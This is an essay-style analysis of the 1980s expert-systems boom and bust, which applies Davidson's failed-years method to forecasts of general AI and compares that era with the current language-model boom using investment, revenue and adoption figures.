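At the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted that useful applications would be "10% AI and 90% other". He hoped the technology would separate from the research field and leave the field with a smaller, less fragile bubble. Something close to this happened to production rules.

Senator reports that rule-based processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems. These rules work much as XCON's did. For example, one might create a purchase order whenever the stock of a part falls below 100. Because the rules run where the company already keeps its data, nobody has to write the costly connection that many stand-alone expert systems needed.

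Expert-system tools also survived in business-rule products. Neuron Data, which sold a shell called NEXPERT, became Blaze Software and used the same tools for business rules. Gaines describes these rules as the middle of three layers, between the databases below and the users' screens above. They set out the company's policies in terms that managers can read and change, so a bank could alter its lending limits without having a programmer search the rest of the software.

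Many such rules are already written down in procedure manuals, tax law or building codes, so the company avoids much of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. But the goal is more modest, since a program that applies the tax code does not reproduce the judgment of an experienced specialist. Seiler, a business-rules entrepreneur whom Gaines cites, insisted that the products were not expert systems.

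Configuration also remained a good use for expert systems. AT&T's configurator in the 1990s was one example, though it relied on product descriptions as much as on rules. IntelliCorp moved into object-oriented programming, in which a program groups data with the procedures that act on them. The analyst Curt Monash writes on Software Memories that this was a better fit for the design of IntelliCorp's product.

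Some classic expert systems also kept running. The drug company Eli Lilly used Gensym's software to monitor its fermentation tanks. Within a few weeks, the specialist who had done this job was satisfied that the program reached the same conclusions as he did from the same data. It saved him 40 hours a month, about a quarter of a full-time job, and paged him or an assistant when it found a problem or its conclusion was uncertain. He took early retirement in 1993, and Lilly's engineers still described the system as a success in 2000. Brittleness did little harm because the program had a narrow task, a continuous supply of data and a person to call when a case fell outside its rules.

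Gaines attributes the disappearance of the label to what he calls the Michie effect, after the British AI pioneer Donald Michie. Once people understand how a technique works, they stop calling it intelligent and it becomes ordinary computing. Gaines had helped found the main workshops on knowledge acquisition, so he had an interest in this reading, but the database and business-rule products support it. They show that the technique was useful but not that it kept improving, and much of the later products' value came from the databases and networks around them.

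AI also kept its place in universities. In 1988, according to Haigh, a task force on the computer science curriculum named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas, and in 1991 a model curriculum prescribed nine lecture hours on them for every student. Feigenbaum shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, only in 1994, and no AI researcher won it for the next 16 years.

The boom left AAAI with savings. In *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, Buchanan (2005) recalls that the association earned substantial income from trade shows and advertising and hired professional managers to invest it. In 1992, interest, dividends and gains on securities came to about $465,000. Without them, AAAI would have lost about $289,000 that year if it had kept its grants and scholarships unchanged.

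### The comparison with relational databases

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which reached the market at about the same time. A relational database stores records in tables, such as one for customers and one for orders, and lets users combine the tables in ways its designers did not plan for. Like expert systems, it began as a bold idea that many people thought impractical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley then built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold the software. Pioneers of both technologies won Turing Awards.

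The database companies thrived because their products became a standard way to store corporate data. Haigh argues that expert systems fared worse because of the skills they required of customers. Companies that had bought the software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it, and a shortage of AI specialists had driven up their wages.

Databases need specialists too, so skills alone do not explain the difference. One database team can support payroll, orders and inventory at once, and each new application can use records the company already keeps, whereas each new expert system needed its own interviews. The cost of another application therefore fell much further with databases.

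Databases were also harder to do without than expert systems. Senator gives the example of an airline reservation that several agents handle over several days. The agents all need the same up-to-date record, so the database is the core of the system. An expert system might help an agent choose a fare, but it has to work with that database, and the airline can still sell tickets without the expert system.

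## How far should the boom have moved forecasts of general AI, then and now?

The ninth indicator, whether specialists revised their forecasts of general AI, is hard to check because few researchers in the 1980s published forecasts with dates.

### What specialists predicted in the 1980s

Only three of the 65 published forecasts of general AI that Muehlhauser examined were from the years 1971 to 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one was by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computer hardware until it reached that level, so they would have arrived at the same dates without expert systems.

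Other well-known researchers gave ranges so wide that almost no news could have changed them. In 1977 John McCarthy said that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and that success would take five to 500 years. In 1981, when XCON was already in daily use, Marvin Minsky of MIT cited McCarthy's range as four to 400 years.

A 1982 *Fortune* article is evidence that some people did connect the boom with general AI. It begins, "Endowing a computer with genuine intelligence would rank in importance with the Industrial Revolution", and asks whether researchers are on the threshold of a breakthrough. Muehlhauser suspects this was only a hook, because most of the article describes how hard it was to get even narrow programs to work. Its last section warns against assuming that success with a simple system is the first step to an intelligent machine.

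The same journalist wrote in 1984 that expert systems had become the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering. But Minsky and Roger Schank argued in the article that the systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. If they were right, the boom was a reason to expect more useful products, but not earlier general AI.

The collection of forecasts is a poor sample of opinion in the 1980s. About 70 percent of it comes from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A collection built this way would have a gap in the 1980s whatever researchers believed at the time. Muehlhauser also came across qualifying forecasts that the collection had missed, and he expects there are many more. The collection also omits Douglas Lenat's expectation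 that Cyc would learn mainly by reading from about 1995, although it came close to a forecast of general AI and grew directly out of work on hand-written knowledge.

Surveys asking when human-level AI would arrive would be better evidence, but Muehlhauser knows of none between 1972 and 2005, a gap that includes the whole boom. In the 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. The boom therefore fails the ninth indicator on the available evidence, but a survey taken in 1985 could have changed that result.

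### A forecast made in 1985

Davidson's method of counting failed years can show whether specialists were right not to change their forecasts. It requires a start date and two numbers. The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance that the first year of serious research would succeed. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the chance of success in later years. With one virtual success and *f* = 1/300, the forecaster starts as if 300 attempts had already produced one success and 299 failures.

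By the end of 1985, a forecaster who started counting in 1956 had 29 real failures to add, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/329. To get the chance for ten years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure:

328/329 × 329/330 × … × 337/338 = 328/338

The chance of at least one success is therefore 10/338, or 3.0 percent. In general, after *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next *m* years is:

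*m* / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Restarting the count in 1980 lowers *n* from 29 to 5. The table shows how much this changes the chance of general AI in the ten years after 1985. The figures are this reference's own calculations.

| First-trial probability | Count starts in 1956 | Count starts in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| 1/50 | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| 1/2 | 25% | 62.5% |

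Davidson prefers values of *f* between 1/1,000 and 1/100 and thinks anything above 1/50 is hard to justify. He bases this partly on 11 major goals in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years to achieve. Within his range the restart hardly matters, because 24 extra failures add little to the 99 or more the forecaster assumed at the start.

The last row uses Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes almost complete ignorance about how hard the problem is. The restart makes a very large difference there, but the rule is not a sensible starting point for a forecast, because it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of building general AI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten.

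The restart has a slightly larger effect if each failure counts for more. With half a virtual success, which Davidson also considers reasonable, the restart raises the estimate at *f* = 1/100 from 5.8 to 8.1 percent.

### What would have justified a bigger change

A forecaster who thought the new method made general AI easier could also have raised *f*. Raising it from 1/300 to 1/100 increases the ten-year chance from 3.0 to 7.2 percent if the count still starts in 1956, and restarting the count in 1980 adds only another 1.6 points. The case for a higher *f* rested on Feigenbaum's claim that a few hundred rules could match a professional. If that had held in field after field, and the resulting systems could have been combined, general AI would have been mostly a matter of writing enough rules.

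A careful forecaster in 1980 might have given this idea a 20 percent chance of being right, using *f* = 1/20 if it was right and keeping *f* = 1/300 and the 1956 start if it was wrong. Five years without general AI would have lowered that chance only to about 17 percent, and her forecast of general AI within the next ten years would have been 7.4 percent. Evidence that expert systems did not steadily improve with more rules should have lowered the chance that the idea was right much faster than the passing years did. If that evidence had cut it from 17 percent to 2 percent, her forecast would have dropped to 3.5 percent, close to what it would have been without the boom.

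Faster growth in research could also have justified a higher forecast. In another version of his method, Davidson counts each 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as one attempt. His benchmark is growth of 4.3 percent a year, the average for the American research workforce from 1930 to 2014. Suppose AI research had grown at that rate until 1980 and then at 23 percent a year, the growth rate of SIGART's membership in the mid-1970s. Each year after 1980 would have contained about five times as many attempts, and the ten-year chance at *f* = 1/300 would have been about 12 percent instead of 3.0 percent.

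But SIGART grew that fast before the boom. And many of the people the boom brought in were writing rules about disk drives or credit cards, which is hard to count as research on general AI.

Davidson's third version counts increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. The boom adds almost nothing on that measure, because people wrote the expert systems' rules by hand.

### Objections to the method

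The method leaves out any evidence about how close researchers are to general AI. Davidson acknowledges this and says it makes his near-term estimates too high. In 1985 a forecaster could see that MYCIN had no concept of death and that XCON could only configure computers, so even a 3 percent chance of general AI within ten years was probably too high.

It also assumes the same chance of success every year. If general AI requires several advances in sequence, the chance is close to zero until most of them are in place. Davidson tested models of this kind and found their estimates came within a factor of two of his own after a few decades. The objection is therefore stronger for 1985, when the field was 29 years old, than for today.

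The choice of *f* is also subjective. Epoch AI points out that it depends heavily on which past technologies a forecaster treats as comparable. Successful projects are easier to find in the historical record than abandoned ones, so a list drawn from that record can make difficult goals look easier than they were.

These objections are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but the conclusion about the start date holds as long as *f* is small. At *f* = 1/100, either start date gives general AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 1995, so the fact that it didn't arrive doesn't show which date was better.

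### Senator's comparison with the present boom

The present boom centers on large language models, which learn to produce language from enormous amounts of text. Senator describes them as another way to capture knowledge. They get it from the internet rather than from the interviews used to build expert systems. This avoids much of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, but nobody has checked all that text for accuracy. Language models are also harder to inspect than XCON, whose rules a maintainer could at least read, because they store what they have learned as a vast set of numbers.

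The present boom is also far larger. AAAI's first conference, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" in the title, while its 2025 conference had 264 with "large language model" or "LLM", up from two in 2023. Senator compares about $1 billion of investment in 1985 with more than $252 billion in 2024. American consumer prices roughly tripled over that period, so the real increase was about 85-fold. The comparison is rough because the later figure covers corporate investment in every kind of AI.

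Senator thinks a boom can end in three ways:

- disillusionment, when the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and funding dries up, as happened to expert systems;
- realism, when enthusiasm fades gradually and the technology becomes one component of larger systems;
- explosion, when the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

He thinks a gradual deflation is by far the most likely outcome for language models, and hopes for it, but does not rule out the third. The categories are useful, though they overlap in historical cases. Expert systems ended in disillusionment for investors, but production rules survived as a component of database software. The internet went through a crash before it transformed the economy. So we could not tell from a fall in AI investment which of the three outcomes we are in.

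### A mathematical model of boom and bust

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models booms and busts as a result of how investors and markets respond to demand. Its main simulation links ten technologies, each with four quantities that change over time.

- Supply, *x*, grows with investment and otherwise decays: *x*′ = *bz* − *dx*.
- Demand, *y*, recovers toward a ceiling and drops as supply meets it: *y*′ = *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − *αxy*.
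- Investment, *z*, grows when supply meets demand and otherwise decays: *z*′ = *αxy* − *cz*.
- The ceiling on demand, *u*, rises with demand for related technologies and never falls. The constant *σ* determines how fast it rises.

The busts happen because investment takes time to add supply. High demand attracts investment, the new supply then uses up the demand, and investment falls until demand recovers. For a single technology with a fixed ceiling, the market settles down if *α*, the strength of the response to demand, is between 0.001 and 0.005. Above 0.005, it cycles regularly without end.

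Linked technologies are less stable. With *α* at only 0.001, raising *σ* from 0.001 to 0.005 turns a steady market into one with irregular booms and busts. Tiny differences in starting conditions then grow large, so even someone who knew the equations could not predict the date of a bust far in advance. Later booms are generally larger than earlier ones, until demand collapses to zero.

Some of the model's assumptions fit expert systems poorly. Demand in the model recovers by itself, but a company that gave up an expert system because nobody could maintain its rules would not want another merely because time had passed. The model also has no separate measure of how well a technology works, so it cannot distinguish a boom in which systems keep improving from one in which they only sell well, the difference that matters most for forecasts of general AI.

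Roman and Bertolotti chose the constants to illustrate typical behavior and did not fit them to a real industry. They compare the results with the 1980s only in words, citing heavy investment, research concentrated in a few firms, and dependence on a single approach. They recommend spreading knowledge more widely between technologies to prevent a winter, but in the full model a higher *σ* destabilizes the simulated market. They say that the work is "not predictive in a temporal sense" and that a new AI winter is plausible but not inevitable. The model shows that overinvestment can cause a bust without an outside shock, but it gives little reason to change one's estimate of how likely a bust is now.

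### The same indicators today

Company accounts, including Anthropic's, provide better evidence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a prospectus for a stock-market listing in the autumn of 2026. CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (2026) reports the company's results for the first nine months of that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

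| | Expert systems | Present boom | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of one major supplier | IntelliCorp: $18.6 million, year to June 1986 | Anthropic: $33.24 billion, January to September 2026 | One company cannot represent the whole industry |
| Growth of that revenue | About 6 percent a year, 1986–89 | Thirteenfold in one year | The growth rates come from different stages of the two booms |
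| Investment | About $1 billion, 1985 | $720–740 billion of capital spending planned by four companies for 2026 | The recent figure includes data centers for ordinary computing |
| Use | Several hundred medium-sized and large systems, about 1990 | 78 percent of organizations use AI for at least one function | An organization may count after very light use |

Anthropic's customers seem to be doing more than experimenting. The number paying at an annual rate of at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, according to CIOL. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that they include more than half of the Fortune 500. Some revenue is less reliable. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, who probably include rival AI laboratories, according to Mint's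 *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

Senator also cites an MIT project's finding that 95 percent of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. That doesn't contradict the sales figures. DuPont had five expert systems in development for every one in use, and it still reported savings. A high failure rate among trials is normal in both successful and unsuccessful booms, so we can't use it to judge which kind this one is.

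The weakest indicator today is the eighth, whether customers' payments finance the next round of investment. Anthropic is getting closer to covering its operating costs with revenue. Its operating loss was about 4 cents per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from more than two dollars a year earlier. Teknowledge lost about 70 cents per dollar of revenue in 1988.

But Anthropic has also committed to about $900 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and Mint reports that about half is due through 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. It therefore needs much more revenue or a lot of outside money. It plans to raise about $62.5 billion from new shares, before fees, and another $26 billion from a private sale to investors, including its computing suppliers.

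General Motors was both a part-owner and a customer of Teknowledge. Today some cloud companies are part-owners of Anthropic and sell computing to it, so this time demand for cloud computing may look stronger than it is.

The largest technology companies are also spending more than their businesses bring in. Free cash flow is the money left after running costs and capital spending. For Google, Meta and Amazon together, it fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Finance.ua's Russian-language summary of a *Financial Times* report. Investors reacted in late October, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Demand for cloud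 computing was growing quickly at the same time, and sales at Google's cloud division more than doubled in a year.

The indicators most relevant to general AI look better for language models than they did for expert systems. The same language model can write software and answer customers' questions without a new knowledge base for each job. Developers can usually estimate in advance how much a larger training run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, though they are worse at foreseeing which new tasks it will be able to do. Computing power is also central to progress, and Davidson reports that spending on the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018.

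### How much weight the precedent deserves

Skeptics can reasonably reply that booms look convincing to the people in them. In 1985 there were paying customers, new companies and large government programs. But Cyc was only a year old, so there was little evidence yet on whether adding knowledge made systems steadily better. People in the present boom may lack equally important evidence.

Muehlhauser thinks he might well have accepted the AI optimism of the 1950s and 1960s after fewer than 15 hours of study and conversations mostly with optimists. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed with skeptics such as the information theorist Claude Shannon. He admits he can't be sure, because he already knows what happened, but the 1980s support his guess that careful study helps. By 1984 critics had correctly identified the main technical weaknesses of expert systems, including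 their brittleness and inability to learn, and builders had not solved them by 1990. A specific weakness that persists despite heavy investment is a better reason to doubt a boom than the excitement around it.

The opposite argument is that one bust is weak evidence about a different kind of boom. As a rough guide, if we start with even odds that a boom ends in a bust, Laplace's rule raises the chance for the next boom to two in three after one example. Even this assumes the two booms are comparable, yet language models have at least part of the predictable improvement that expert systems lacked, and they clearly benefit from more computing power. The precedent is most relevant to finance, because both booms depended on investors to fund growth that revenue from customers did not yet cover.

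A forecaster can therefore take the risk of a financial bust seriously without concluding that progress toward general AI would stop. Restarting the count in 2012, when neural networks made a breakthrough in computer vision, changes the forecast about as little as restarting it in 1980 did. At *f* = 1/300, the 2012 restart raises the chance of general AI in the ten years after 2026 from 2.6 to 3.1 percent.

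The amount of computing matters more. The version of Davidson's method that counts it can be run with *f* equivalent to 1/300 a year and a middling assumption about how much computing matters compared with research. The chance of general AI by 2036 is then 13 percent if the largest training run by that year costs $100 billion, and 7 percent if it costs $100 million. Companies have very probably spent more than $100 million on a run already. On those assumptions, even a severe and lasting bust would cut the forecast by less than half.
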